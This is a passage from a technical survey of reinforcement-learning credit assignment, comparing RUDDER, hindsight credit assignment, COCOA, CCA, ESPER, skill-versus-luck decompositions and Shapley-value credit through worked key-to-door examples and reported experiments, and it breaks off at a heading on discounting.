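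The derivation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the differences are independent, so none can carry information about an earlier one. The second is that the return cannot be predicted from the last state, either because the states never stored the relevant information or because the designer removed it. Taking differences removes records that stay constant, but not later changes that depend on the earlier action. For example, if the door used up the key, the difference at the door would be −1 in successful episodes and 0 in failed ones, and the model could again predict the return at that point.

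Independence also rules out a bell that the agent rings mostly after taking the key. The theory thus excludes the correlated events that cause spurious credit, but taking differences alone does not remove them. In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the current frame and the pixel-wise difference between consecutive frames. The current frame can still show the results of earlier actions, so this version relies on the LSTM and its training to limit explaining away. Their main Atari experiment compared RUDDER with an agent without redistribution, so it did not measure how much the frame differences contributed.

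### Working backwards from a later state

The opposite error arises in methods that start from an outcome and look for the actions that made it likely. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, introduced a method of this kind, known as HCA. It compares the probability of an action before and after a future state is known. The policy gives the first probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The second is the hindsight probability $h(a \mid s, s')$, the chance that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ given that it later reached $s'$. By Bayes' rule,

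$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference to reaching $s'$, above 1 if it makes $s'$ more likely, and below 1 if it makes $s'$ less likely. HCA multiplies each later reward by this ratio to find out how much the action was worth:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{h(a \mid s, S_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_{t+k}\Big].$$

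Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and the average covers all episodes that pass through $s$, whichever action the agent took there. In the running example, the agent takes the key half the time, but an agent at the door with the key took it with probability 1. The ratio for taking the key is therefore $1/0.5 = 2$, and the ratio for leaving it is 0. Half of the episodes end with the reward of 10, so taking the key is worth $0.5 \times 2 \times 10 = 10$ and leaving it is worth 0.

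HCA does not hand the agent a redistributed reward. It uses the weighted rewards directly when it updates the policy. Its attraction is that rewards unrelated to an action drop out of that action's advantage, and that one episode can inform the agent about actions it did not take. Learning $h$ is also an ordinary classification task, in which a network sees the current state and a later one and predicts which action the agent took. (Knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from an action's contribution, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out.)

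### When every action looks necessary

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, identified a serious weakness in HCA. They write the comparison as a contribution coefficient. For an outcome $u$ that may occur at any later time,

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

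The coefficient is 0 if the action has no effect on how often $u$ occurs. If $u$ is the full later state, this gives HCA.

Suppose an agent already holds the key and then rings the bell with probability 1/2. It will receive 10 at the door either way, but the state at the door records whether it rang. If that state is "key held, bell rung", the agent must have rung the bell, so the coefficient is +1 for ringing and −1 for silence, and HCA credits ringing with +10 and silence with −10. In a silent episode the signs are reversed. The two kinds of episode are equally common, so the credit correctly averages to zero, but HCA still gives a large credit to an irrelevant choice in every episode.

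This differs from confounding because ringing the bell does cause the agent to reach a state in which the bell has rung. Meulemans and colleagues show that, when the agent observes the full state, the coefficient equals the effect of forcing the agent to take the action. But the coefficient measures the action's effect on a state that includes irrelevant details, when only its effect on the reward matters.

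In the extreme case, HCA loses all its advantage. Many agents learn by following the policy gradient, an estimate of how small changes to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the expected return. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, multiplies the direction that makes each chosen action more likely, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)$, by the sum of all rewards from that step on. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, because each action gets credit for every later reward, whether or not it affected that reward.

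Meulemans and colleagues proved that HCA reduces to REINFORCE if each sequence of actions leads to its own state. (Their proof uses a slightly simplified HCA, which performed as well as the original in their test.) The later state then reveals the whole sequence, so $p(a \mid s, s')$ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for all others. The coefficient is $1/\pi(A_t \mid S_t) - 1$ for the action taken and −1 for the rest. For a later reward $R$, the update becomes

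$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid S_t)\, w(S_t,a,s')\, R = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}\,R - R\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid S_t) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\, R.$$

The second sum is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is the REINFORCE update.

Few environments meet this condition exactly, but many come close. Almost any change of action slightly alters camera images and continuous measurements. An agent with a memory is affected even more, since its internal state summarises its whole history. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a musician who plays both violin and keyboard. A small shift of a finger changes the pitch on the violin, but makes no difference on the keyboard if the finger still hits the right key. Crediting actions for the exact finger position therefore makes sense for the violin but gives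 far too much credit on the keyboard.

### Conditioning on the reward

COCOA, the remedy from Meulemans and colleagues, keeps the coefficient but replaces the full state as the outcome $u$ with either the value of the reward (COCOA-reward) or learned features of the object that gave it (COCOA-feature). In the bell example, when the agent holds the key, it rings the bell in half of the episodes that end with a reward of 10, exactly as often as its policy prescribes. The coefficient for ringing is therefore 0 in every episode, and no noise remains.

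With exact coefficients, the gradient is unbiased as long as $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. Both the full state and the reward value meet this condition, so HCA and COCOA give the same gradient on average. Spurious credit from exact state-based coefficients therefore slows learning but doesn't change what the agent eventually learns to do.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for a task with a single final reward and a single choice to optimise, using less detailed outcomes never increases the variance of the gradient estimate. Conditioning on the reward gives the lowest variance, conditioning on the full state gives more, and REINFORCE gives the most, although methods next to each other in this order can tie. This holds because the estimate for a less detailed outcome is an average of the estimates for the more detailed outcomes it groups together. In the bell example,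 grouping the two door states averages +10 and −10 to 0.

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether this holds beyond the simple case in a tree with six actions per node and a depth of four, where every action has a fixed, randomly assigned reward. The tree is small enough to compute all coefficients exactly, which excludes learning errors. When neighbouring nodes shared no children, so that each path led to its own state, HCA's variance was as high as REINFORCE's. It fell as the nodes shared more children. They also split each reward value into more and more artificial categories, which added detail to the outcome without making it better at predicting the reward. The variance rose from COCOA-reward's level towards HCA's.

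Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a version of HCA that conditions on the whole return, but Meulemans and colleagues found that it can be biased even with exact hindsight probabilities. In their example, a policy chooses between rewards of 1 and −2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3. The formula's proof requires that every return reachable from a state remain reachable after each action, and here each action leads to only one of the two returns.

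### A key among a hundred apples

The main experiment uses a one-dimensional version of the key-to-door task on which Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns. The agent can pick up the key only in the first step, each apple lies on its left or right, and the door leads to a treasure. At a distance of 100, each apple is worth 0.02 or 0.18 at random and the treasure is worth 0.04. If the agent collects every apple, chance typically changes the apple total by about 0.8, or 20 times the value of the treasure.

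The state records whether the agent has the key throughout, so HCA treats the key choice as a contribution to every apple. If the agent took the key with probability 1/2, the exact coefficient for taking it would be +1 in each apple state the agent reached with the key. The random apple rewards then obscure the useful signal from the treasure. COCOA can assign the key a coefficient of 0 for apples, because the agent collects them equally often with or without it.

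Meulemans and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds. With exact coefficients, COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately and matched an agent that used perfect action values. Both versions of HCA barely outperformed REINFORCE and failed to pick up the key consistently in the available episodes. With learned coefficients, the two COCOA methods learned faster than all the others, while state-based HCA outperformed only REINFORCE. COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew from 20 to 100, while the other methods got worse.

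The exact-coefficient result rules out poor learning of the hindsight probabilities as the reason for HCA's failure. A variant that conditioned on the return, but without the bias described above, also performed far worse than COCOA-reward. The return sums the rewards from the apples and the treasure, so noise from the apples again affects the credit for the key.

COCOA also did best in a task where the noise came from the agent's own later choices. The agent chose between objects in several contexts and received the reward for each choice only after dealing with other contexts. The state recorded whether each choice had been correct until its reward arrived. COCOA's coefficients linked actions mostly to rewards from the same context, while HCA's also linked them to rewards from other contexts.

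### When two rewards look the same

A reward's value does not always identify its source. To test this, Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the two kinds of apple. COCOA-reward performed noticeably worse, while COCOA-feature continued to do well.

A rough calculation explains the drop. Suppose each of 50 apples has the same value as the treasure, and the agent collects all the apples, always tries the door, and takes the key half of the time. It sees the shared value 51 times with the key and 50 times without it, or 50.5 times on average. The coefficient for taking the key is therefore $51/50.5 - 1$, or about 0.01. If the treasure's value differed from the apples', the coefficient would be 1. The exact coefficients would still give the right gradient on average, because the small coefficient applies to about 50 rewards. But a network that learns the coefficient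 with an error of 0.02 could easily get its sign wrong.

COCOA-feature avoids this by training a network to predict rewards from states and actions and using the network's internal features as the outcome. The features must distinguish a treasure from an apple without keeping irrelevant details of the state, or HCA's problem would return. Meulemans and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, so that the network would discard unneeded information, and rounded the features to discrete values.

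The features also help when an object's value changes. In a version without a door, the treasure became harmful after 60,000 episodes. COCOA-feature adapted almost at once, because picking up the key still led to the same object and only its value had changed. COCOA-reward had to learn about a new reward value but still adapted quickly, while agents with ordinary value functions had to relearn the value of every state that led to the treasure.

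Neither version solves the problem if every state has its own reward. For instance, if a robot's reward is its exact distance from a target, the reward can reveal the state almost completely, and COCOA becomes as noisy as HCA. Grouping similar rewards or adding noise to them reduces the variance but introduces some bias, because the outcome no longer predicts the reward exactly.

### Learned coefficients can point the wrong way

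All the guarantees so far assume exact coefficients, but in practice a network has to learn them, and its errors need not cancel. Suppose the agent that holds the key again rings with probability 1/2. The network correctly gives ringing a hindsight probability of 1 when the door state shows that the bell was rung, but gives it 0.2 instead of 0 when the bell is silent. The coefficient for ringing is then +1 in episodes with the bell and $0.2/0.5 - 1 = -0.6$ in silent ones. With a reward of 10, ringing receives +10 and −6, an average of +2, and silence receives an average of −2. As long as the error lasts, the agent will learn to ring.

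This can outweigh a real loss of reward. If ringing reduced the reward to 9, its average credit would be $(9 - 6)/2 = +1.5$, and silence would receive −1.5. The update would favour ringing even though ringing makes the agent worse off. Conditioning on the reward does not remove the danger, because COCOA's coefficients also have to be learned. But Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA tolerates considerable error. When they distorted the exact models by random factors, COCOA-reward's gradient had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than HCA's over a wide range of distortions.

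Learning the coefficients is difficult partly because they depend on the policy, which keeps changing. Schubert's (2022) master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that HCA's learned hindsight probabilities did not track these changes well, and that extra training on episodes from a different policy could make them worse. With perfect hindsight probabilities, however, HCA clearly outperformed an ordinary policy-gradient agent on all of Schubert's tasks. This seems to conflict with HCA's failure in the apple task, but in some of Schubert's tasks different actions could lead to the same later state, and the tree experiment suggests that HCA should do better under those conditions.

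In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) tested HCA on Atari games and found that a direct implementation barely learned and could collapse when returns were negative. If the hindsight network has not yet learned to use the later state, a negative return pushes the policy towards whichever action the network considers least likely, whether or not that action is good. They prevented this collapse by replacing the rewards with estimated advantages. They also used the current policy as the starting point for the hindsight probabilities and, in some tests, capped these probabilities at three times the policy's own. Across 32 games, the improved method beat A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on 10, did about as well on 8, did worse on 12, and never rose above random play on the other two.

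BeamRider, one of the successful games, still showed a clear case of spurious credit. Three steps before a shot hit its target, the network gave positive credit to every action that kept the ship where it was. Staying still made the exact later state more likely, because that state included the ship's position, but it did not cause the hit. The network had no information about which parts of the state mattered for the reward.

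Schubert gave a version of HCA a graph of which state variables affect which others, and the method ignored variables that did not contribute to the outcome. In tasks with added irrelevant variables, this version outperformed ordinary HCA in every test and the policy-gradient agent in several. However, the graph came from the designer, so the method did not have to discover it.

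## Can learned credit tell skill from luck?

In most of the examples so far, holding the key determined the return. Now suppose the reward at the door depends on a coin toss. An agent with the key receives 20 for heads and 0 for tails, and an agent without it still receives 0. Holding the key is still worth 10 on average, so a perfect running prediction starts at 5 and rises to 10 when the agent takes the key. As with the sticking lock, chance then determines the credit for the door step, which is +10 if the prediction rises to 20 and −10 if it falls to 0. The coin toss is a simple example of luck, the part of the return due to chance in the environment rather than the agent's actions.

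### Luck that averages out

The +10 and −10 are equally likely, so they average to zero and no policy gains from them. They only add variance, and how much this matters depends on how the agent uses the credit. If it learns from the immediate redistributed reward, it gets +5 for taking the key and −5 for leaving it in every episode, however the coin lands. If it adds up all later rewards, its estimate for any earlier action includes the ±10. With that much noise, the agent would need about 800 episodes with each of two actions before a difference of 1 between them reached twice its standard error.

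A real credit model also has to learn the averages from lucky and unlucky episodes. In 20 episodes where the agent held the key, half of them with the bell, the average returns with and without the bell will typically differ by about 4.5 because of the coin alone. A flexible network can fit this difference as an effect of the bell, which creates spurious credit without any confounder. This error shrinks with more data, and with 2,000 episodes the typical difference is below 0.5.

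Models that fit per-step rewards to the total behave differently. If their input does not include the coin, their best fit gives every episode with the key a total reward of 10. The return mismatch is then −10 after heads and +10 after tails. This averages to zero, so the new task is return-equivalent, though not strictly so, and the coin no longer adds noise to the agent's rewards.

### Luck that becomes bias

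The averaging works only if it includes both good and bad luck. Suppose an agent with the key can choose between the coin door and a safe door that always gives a reward of 12. It picks each door half of the time, so its expected reward before choosing is 11.

| | Safe door | Coin door, heads | Coin door, tails | Coin door, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 12 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Change in expected return | +1 | +9 | −11 | −1 |
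| Same, with negative credit set to 0 | +1 | +9 | 0 | +4.5 |

The full credit correctly favours the safe door. Clipping the negative credit removes the effect of bad luck but keeps the effect of good luck, so the agent learns to gamble. Training on more episodes won't correct this.

Training only on successful episodes has a similar effect. If success means a return above 15, every successful episode contains the coin door, so an agent that imitates these episodes will always choose it. A credit model fitted to the same episodes would learn that the coin door gives a reward of 20, because the episodes in which it gave no reward are missing from the data.

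### Agents that counted on luck

This problem became well known through agents that have no credit model. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return the episode went on to achieve. To use it, one sets a high target return and has the agent take the predicted actions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance.

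Their simplest example offers three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The recorded data contain each action equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half of the time but −2.5 on average, so among the episodes with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain this gamble. An agent that aims for a reward of 1 copies these proportions and earns

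$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, when it could have had 1 every time. The proportions stay the same with unlimited data. Aiming higher doesn't help either, since only a gamble can pay more than 1.

Paster and colleagues also proved when a target is safe to use. Let $z$ be the target, for example a return of 20. An agent trained in this way reaches $z$ reliably if and only if

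$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Once the actions are known, learning that the episode reached $z$ must give no further information about how chance events turned out. A return of 20 at the coin door fails this test because it shows that the coin landed heads.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. The groups must reflect what the agent did, not how lucky it was. One network therefore assigns the groups, and a second predicts the next state with the group as an extra input. Training penalises the first network if the group improves the prediction. Putting all episodes into one group would avoid this penalty, so the groups must also help predict the agent's actions. In the coin-door example, the ideal groups would be "safe door", with an average return of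 12, and "coin door", with an average of 10.

The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible expected return. CQL learns action values from recorded data.

| Task | Agent given a target return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
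| 2048, a number puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL solves the gambling task because it averages over wins and losses. Recorded data can therefore teach an agent not to gamble, and the problem comes from selecting episodes by their outcome. Earlier tests mostly failed to reveal this problem because they used robot simulations and Atari games in which chance plays little or no part.

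*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) likewise restricts the target to what the agent can control. It guarantees that the resulting policy achieves its given target, and it outperformed ordinary return targets in highly random environments, but it could not combine good parts of different mediocre episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original error more precisely as solving a different problem, because a high target favours actions whose best outcomes are high rather than those with the highest average.

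Selecting on success is not always harmful, however. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the real objective. If the two agree, imitating successful episodes improves the policy, and the remaining risk is too much caution where actions have little influence. In the two-door example, if success means receiving anything, all visits to the safe door succeed and half of those to the coin door do. An agent that imitates success will then choose the safe door two thirds of the time, which raises its chance of receiving something from 75% to 83%. But if the objective were average reward and heads paid 30, the coin door would be worth 15 on average, and the same imitation would move the agent away from the better door.

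### A separate term for luck

A credit model can also keep the bad luck in the data and give luck a place of its own. Pan and Schölkopf do this by treating the environment as a second player, called nature, which chooses the next state after each action. The environment's contribution, described earlier, is then nature's own advantage, $B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$, where $s'$ is the state that nature chooses. The return of every episode splits exactly into three parts:

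$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The parts are the average return, the agent's skill and its luck. For the original coin-toss door, where the agent takes the key half the time, they are as follows.

| Episode | Average return | Key choice (skill) | Coin (luck) | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, heads | 5 | +5 | +10 | 20 |
| Key, tails | 5 | +5 | −10 | 0 |
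| No key | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two episodes have the same return, but taking the key earns +5 in one and leaving it earns −5 in the other.

Pan and Schölkopf learn the three parts by fitting them to recorded returns with least squares, under two constraints. In each state, the skill terms must average to zero over the agent's policy. After each action, the luck terms must average to zero over the possible next states. These constraints separate skill from luck. At the door the agent has only one option, so its skill term there must be zero and the whole ±10 must be credited to the coin. With enough variety in the data, the solution is unique, and the data can come from any policy. Pan and colleagues' earlier method has no luck term and needs data from the current policy.

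The second constraint is the weak point because it requires the probabilities of the next states. Pan and Schölkopf estimate them with an additional network that compresses nature's possible responses into a small set of codes. This takes extra computation, and errors in the network can cause luck to be credited as skill. If the network puts the chance of heads at 60% instead of 50%, the fit to the returns is still perfect, but the luck terms become +8 and −12, and the credit for taking the key rises from 5 to 6.

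They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 training runs per setting. In the games without randomness, agents with and without the luck term did about equally well, as expected, because there is no luck to model. An agent that reused old data without correcting for either skill or luck did much worse. In the games with randomness, the agent with both terms did best, followed by the agent with only the skill term and then the uncorrected agent. Tree Backup, an established method for learning from old data, did comparably well in the deterministic games but was only slightly better than the uncorrected agent in the random ones. These results are good evidence that modelling luck helps an agent learn, but the experiments measured game scores, not the accuracy of the individual skill and luck terms.

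### Judging an action with hindsight

A learner can remove luck without predicting the next state. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with the example of Alice, who plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A simple learning rule would reinforce everything Alice did. To avoid this, Alice should compare the win with what one could expect from a team that included Megan. Comparing it with her expectations before the game would not be enough, because she had no reason to expect a strong teammate.

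Policy-gradient methods already subtract a baseline from the return, usually $V(S_t)$, to reduce noise. Mesnard and colleagues add information $\Phi_t$ from later in the episode, such as Megan's skill. If $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\,\big[G_t - V(S_t, \Phi_t)\big].$$

The hindsight information must be independent of the action $A_t$, given the state. The average effect of the baseline then splits into a product:

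$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\,V(S_t,\Phi_t) \mid S_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t) \mid S_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(S_t,\Phi_t) \mid S_t\big].$$

The first factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't change the average update. It also never increases the mean square of the return.

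Suppose everyone can see the coin at the door, with or without the key. The average return is 10 in episodes with heads and 0 in episodes with tails. Using these averages as baselines gives a signal of +10 for taking the key and −10 for leaving it when the coin is heads, and 0 for either choice when it is tails. Taking the key still gets +5 on average. The mean squared signal is 50, down from 75 with the ordinary baseline of 5.

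If $\Phi_t$ also reveals whether the agent held the key, the baseline equals the return in every episode and every action gets zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", because the agent learns as if chance controlled everything. The error resembles explaining away, since information recorded later receives the credit that should go to the action.

CCA trains a network to extract $\Phi_t$ from the whole episode. Training rewards the network when $\Phi_t$ helps predict the return and penalizes it when another network can predict the action from $\Phi_t$. This removes the action from $\Phi_t$ but keeps chance, which for CCA includes the agent's own choices after the action being credited. ESPER uses similar adversarial training to remove chance from its summary of an episode while keeping the actions.

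In a simple experiment, an agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to answer with the same number. Its reward fell with the squared error and included random noise. It also received feedback that mixed the number, the answer and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy-gradient agent got much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. With very little noise, however, CCA did worse than the ordinary agent. Its hindsight information still contained some information about the action, so the method attributed part of the agent's own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty reduced performance dramatically.

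Mesnard and colleagues also made a version of the key-to-door task in which opening the door gave a reward of 1 and each of ten apples was worth either 1 or 10. All apples in an episode had the same value, so collecting all ten gave 10 or 100, depending on luck. CCA learned to take the key faster and more reliably than the other methods, including two versions of HCA. An ordinary actor-critic agent, which learns a policy together with a baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. When every apple was worth 1, both the actor-critic agent and CCA solved the task perfectly. A hindsight baseline is thus most useful when luck has a large effect on reward, and the guessing task shows that it can do harm when that effect is small.

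### Replaying the episode with other actions

The replay method of Li and colleagues can also replace several actions at once. For an episode with $T$ actions $X_1, \dots, X_T$, let $Z$ be any subset of them. The simulator replays the episode, but a baseline policy chooses the actions in $Z$ again. If $Y$ is the recorded return and $Y_Z$ is the return of the replay, the joint contribution of these actions is $f(Z) = Y - Y_Z$. The credit for a single action is its Shapley value:

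$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \subseteq \{X_1,\dots,X_T\} \setminus \{X_t\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{X_t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

The bracket measures how much $X_t$ adds when the simulator has already replaced the actions in $Z$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the actions in $Z$ come before $X_t$.

For a small case without a coin, suppose that the agent takes the key half of the time and, if it has the key, turns it in the lock half of the time. Only doing both pays 10. In a successful episode, choosing either action again gives 10 half of the time, so each contributes 5 alone. Choosing both again gives 10 only a quarter of the time, so together they contribute 7.5. The credit for taking the key is therefore

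$$\tfrac12 (5 - 0) + \tfrac12 (7.5 - 5) = 3.75,$$

and turning it gets the same. The credits add up to the joint contribution of 7.5.

During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline, so the credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a complete replay under the same policy. This difference averages to zero for every policy, so the agent cannot use the totals to tell which policy is better and has to learn from differences between actions. Li and colleagues state that the average policy update is the same as with the original rewards, but this is not quite true in the small example. Taking the key receives an average credit of 2.5 over all episodes in which the agent takes it, which equals its advantage. Turning the key receives 3.75, but its advantage is 5, so its update is in the right direction but a quarter too small.

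An episode with 100 actions has about $10^{30}$ subsets, so the method samples them. It samples very small and very large subsets more often, since these have the greatest weight in the formula. Each replay is used to update the credit of every action.

Li and colleagues score each method against a sum rule and their four criteria for causal credit. The table gives their scores on Fork, a task in which only the first of 100 actions matters.

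| Criterion | Requirement | RUDDER | Pan and Schölkopf | CCA | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal admissibility | An action without effect gets no credit | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Causal power | An action with an effect gets some credit | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Causal normality | For equal effects, an action gets less credit if the policy would have taken it anyway | no | no | no | yes |
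| Effect scaling | For equal baselines, a larger effect gets more credit | no | no | partly | yes |
| Sum rule | The credits add up | yes | no | no | yes |

RUDDER fails on admissibility because its prediction changes with every random reward, as it does with the coin. Some of the other verdicts seem too strict. In Fork, the exact advantage of the right first action under a random policy is 0.5, so a method that estimates advantages should at least pass on causal power.

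### Skill versus Luck, Fork and the Combinatorial Lock

In the main experiment, Skill versus Luck, each episode lasts 100 steps. The agent's first action takes it down either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or nothing. On the luck branch, the agent soon receives a similar reward with probability 1/2, whatever it does. An agent that knows the right last action should choose the skill branch. Li and colleagues compared φ-PPO, which is PPO trained on Shapley credit, with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and a range of credit methods, including RUDDER, Synthetic Returns, HCA, COCOA and CCA. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds. A run counted as a success if the agent chose the right action more than 90% of the time, wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

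Without added noise, several rival methods matched or beat φ-PPO, whose own credit was noisy because it used only one replay per episode. HCA failed because both branches end in the same observation. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards, φ-PPO had the highest success rate and, among successful runs, learned fastest. All the other methods got worse, including RUDDER, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. φ-PPO's advantage therefore appears when luck obscures the effect of the actions. Li and colleagues also plot results for noise of up to 100, but discuss only levels 0 and 3.

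They point out that only Shapley credit gives the first action more credit in a successful skill episode than in a successful luck episode. But an untrained agent can't use this difference to choose a branch. While the agent still picks the last action at random, both branches are worth about the same, and the Shapley credit for the first action averages to zero on each.

Fork contains much more noise. Each of its 100 rewards varies with a standard deviation of 10, and the right first action raises the last one by 1 on average. Without discounting, the return's standard deviation is 100 times as large as the effect. Over 1,000 runs, φ-PPO succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time, and PPO 5% of the time. φ-PPO needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, or half as many simulated steps counting replays. The published comparison on this task does not include RUDDER or the other credit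 methods.

The Combinatorial Lock tests delay instead of luck. The agent must choose correctly at each of 5 to 25 steps to get a reward of 1, and at every step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode with about half that reward. Li and colleagues started every method with one perfect episode and ran 20 seeds per length. Only φ-PPO with prioritised replay, which revisits the parts of old episodes with the largest credits, still worked beyond 10 steps, and all rival methods had failed by 15. Neither Shapley credit nor prioritised replay was enough alone. The method used 16 replays per episode here, so it needed fewer episodes than its rivals but not fewer simulated steps. It also got worse on the longest locks, because a replay with several new actions almost never reaches the end.

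### What replays require

Counting the replays as simulated steps makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't account for the need for a resettable simulator. Resetting is easy in a small grid world, but a robot in a real kitchen or a conversation with a person cannot be returned to an earlier state. RUDDER, CCA and the method of Pan and Schölkopf can all learn from ordinary episodes, without resets.

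Li and colleagues use a one-step task to show why shared randomness helps. The return is $100U + X$, where $U$ is a coin toss worth 0 or 1 and $X$ is the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The return has a variance of 2,500, but if two runs use the same toss, changing the action from 0 to 1 always adds exactly 1, so the credit has no noise.

Their own replay rule would not achieve this, because it treats the noise for different actions as independent and so makes a new toss for a different action. The difference between the two returns then has a variance of 5,000, twice that of the return itself. If a single toss set the same reward for two doors, the choice of door would never matter, but the rule would toss again for the other door, and so credit the choice after heads and blame it after tails.

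Li and colleagues list the exclusion of such shared noise as a limitation and acknowledge that less noise cancels once a replay leaves the recorded path. In Fork, the first action changes every later state, so under the published rule, a replay with a different first action would redraw all the later noise. The paper attributes its success on Fork to cancelled noise, but it is therefore unclear how much of that success came from cancellation.

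All of these tests are also small. The largest environment, DoorKey, has 400 states. Li and colleagues used it only to display credit along one perfect episode, with 4,096 replays instead of the 1 or 16 they used in training. They leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

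## When can an agent raise the redistributed reward without raising the true return?

An agent cannot raise the redistributed reward without raising the true return if the redistributed rewards add up to the true return in every episode it could produce. This holds however wrong the credit is, and Theorem 1 of the RUDDER paper relies on it. But many credit models match the true return only on their training episodes, and an agent trained on their credit can then produce new episodes in which the two totals differ.

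### Why matching totals protect the best policy

Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a reward redistribution as a fixed procedure that spreads each episode's return over its steps. The procedure does not alter how the environment responds to actions, so a policy produces the same episodes with the same probabilities. Each episode also keeps its total reward, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies do not change. This holds even if the procedure gives the whole return to a randomly chosen step. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state.

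Equal totals guarantee that the best policies remain the best, but they aren't necessary. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it is enough for each policy's redistributed return to be a strictly increasing function of its true return. Uniform division in the running example meets this condition, because its return of $1.25 + 7.5p$ is 1.25 plus three quarters of the true return. The Shapley credits of Li and colleagues also meet it if the baseline policy is fixed, because their total is then the true return minus the baseline's average return, which is the same for every policy.

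The theorem assumes that episodes are finite and that the agent maximises total undiscounted reward over the whole episode. The procedure must also preserve that total in episodes that are new to the credit model.

### Ringing three times

Suppose the agent now has three steps between entering the room and trying the door. Fetching the key takes two steps and each ring takes one. In every training episode, the agent either fetched the key and rang once, for a return of 10, or did neither, for a return of 0. Because the two events always occurred together, the credit model splits the 10 equally, giving 5 for the key and 5 for each ring.

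| What the agent does | True return | Redistributed reward | Return mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key and rings once | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fetches the key only | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Rings three times | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has no training error, because only the first and last rows occurred in training. But an agent that maximises the redistributed reward will leave the key, ring three times, and get a true return of 0.

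The false credit is harmful here because the agent can collect it repeatedly. If the model gave credit only for the first ring, the agent would still do best to fetch the key and ring once, even with the equal split. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot limit credit to the first ring unless the state records whether the bell has rung.

In principle, an agent trained with Ren and colleagues' method could raise the redistributed reward without raising the true return, because nothing forces the per-step rewards to add up to the true return on new episodes. Agents trained on synthetic returns alone, as in the Skiing experiment, have even less protection, because their per-step rewards need not add up to the true return even on recorded episodes.

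An agent has less to gain from repeating an action when each reward is the difference between consecutive predictions. These differences add up to the last prediction, so a second ring earns nothing unless it raises the prediction again. If the network's output cannot exceed 10, no episode can earn more than 10 in total. An agent could still gain by reaching a situation where the network wrongly predicts 10.

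### Discounting after the redistribution

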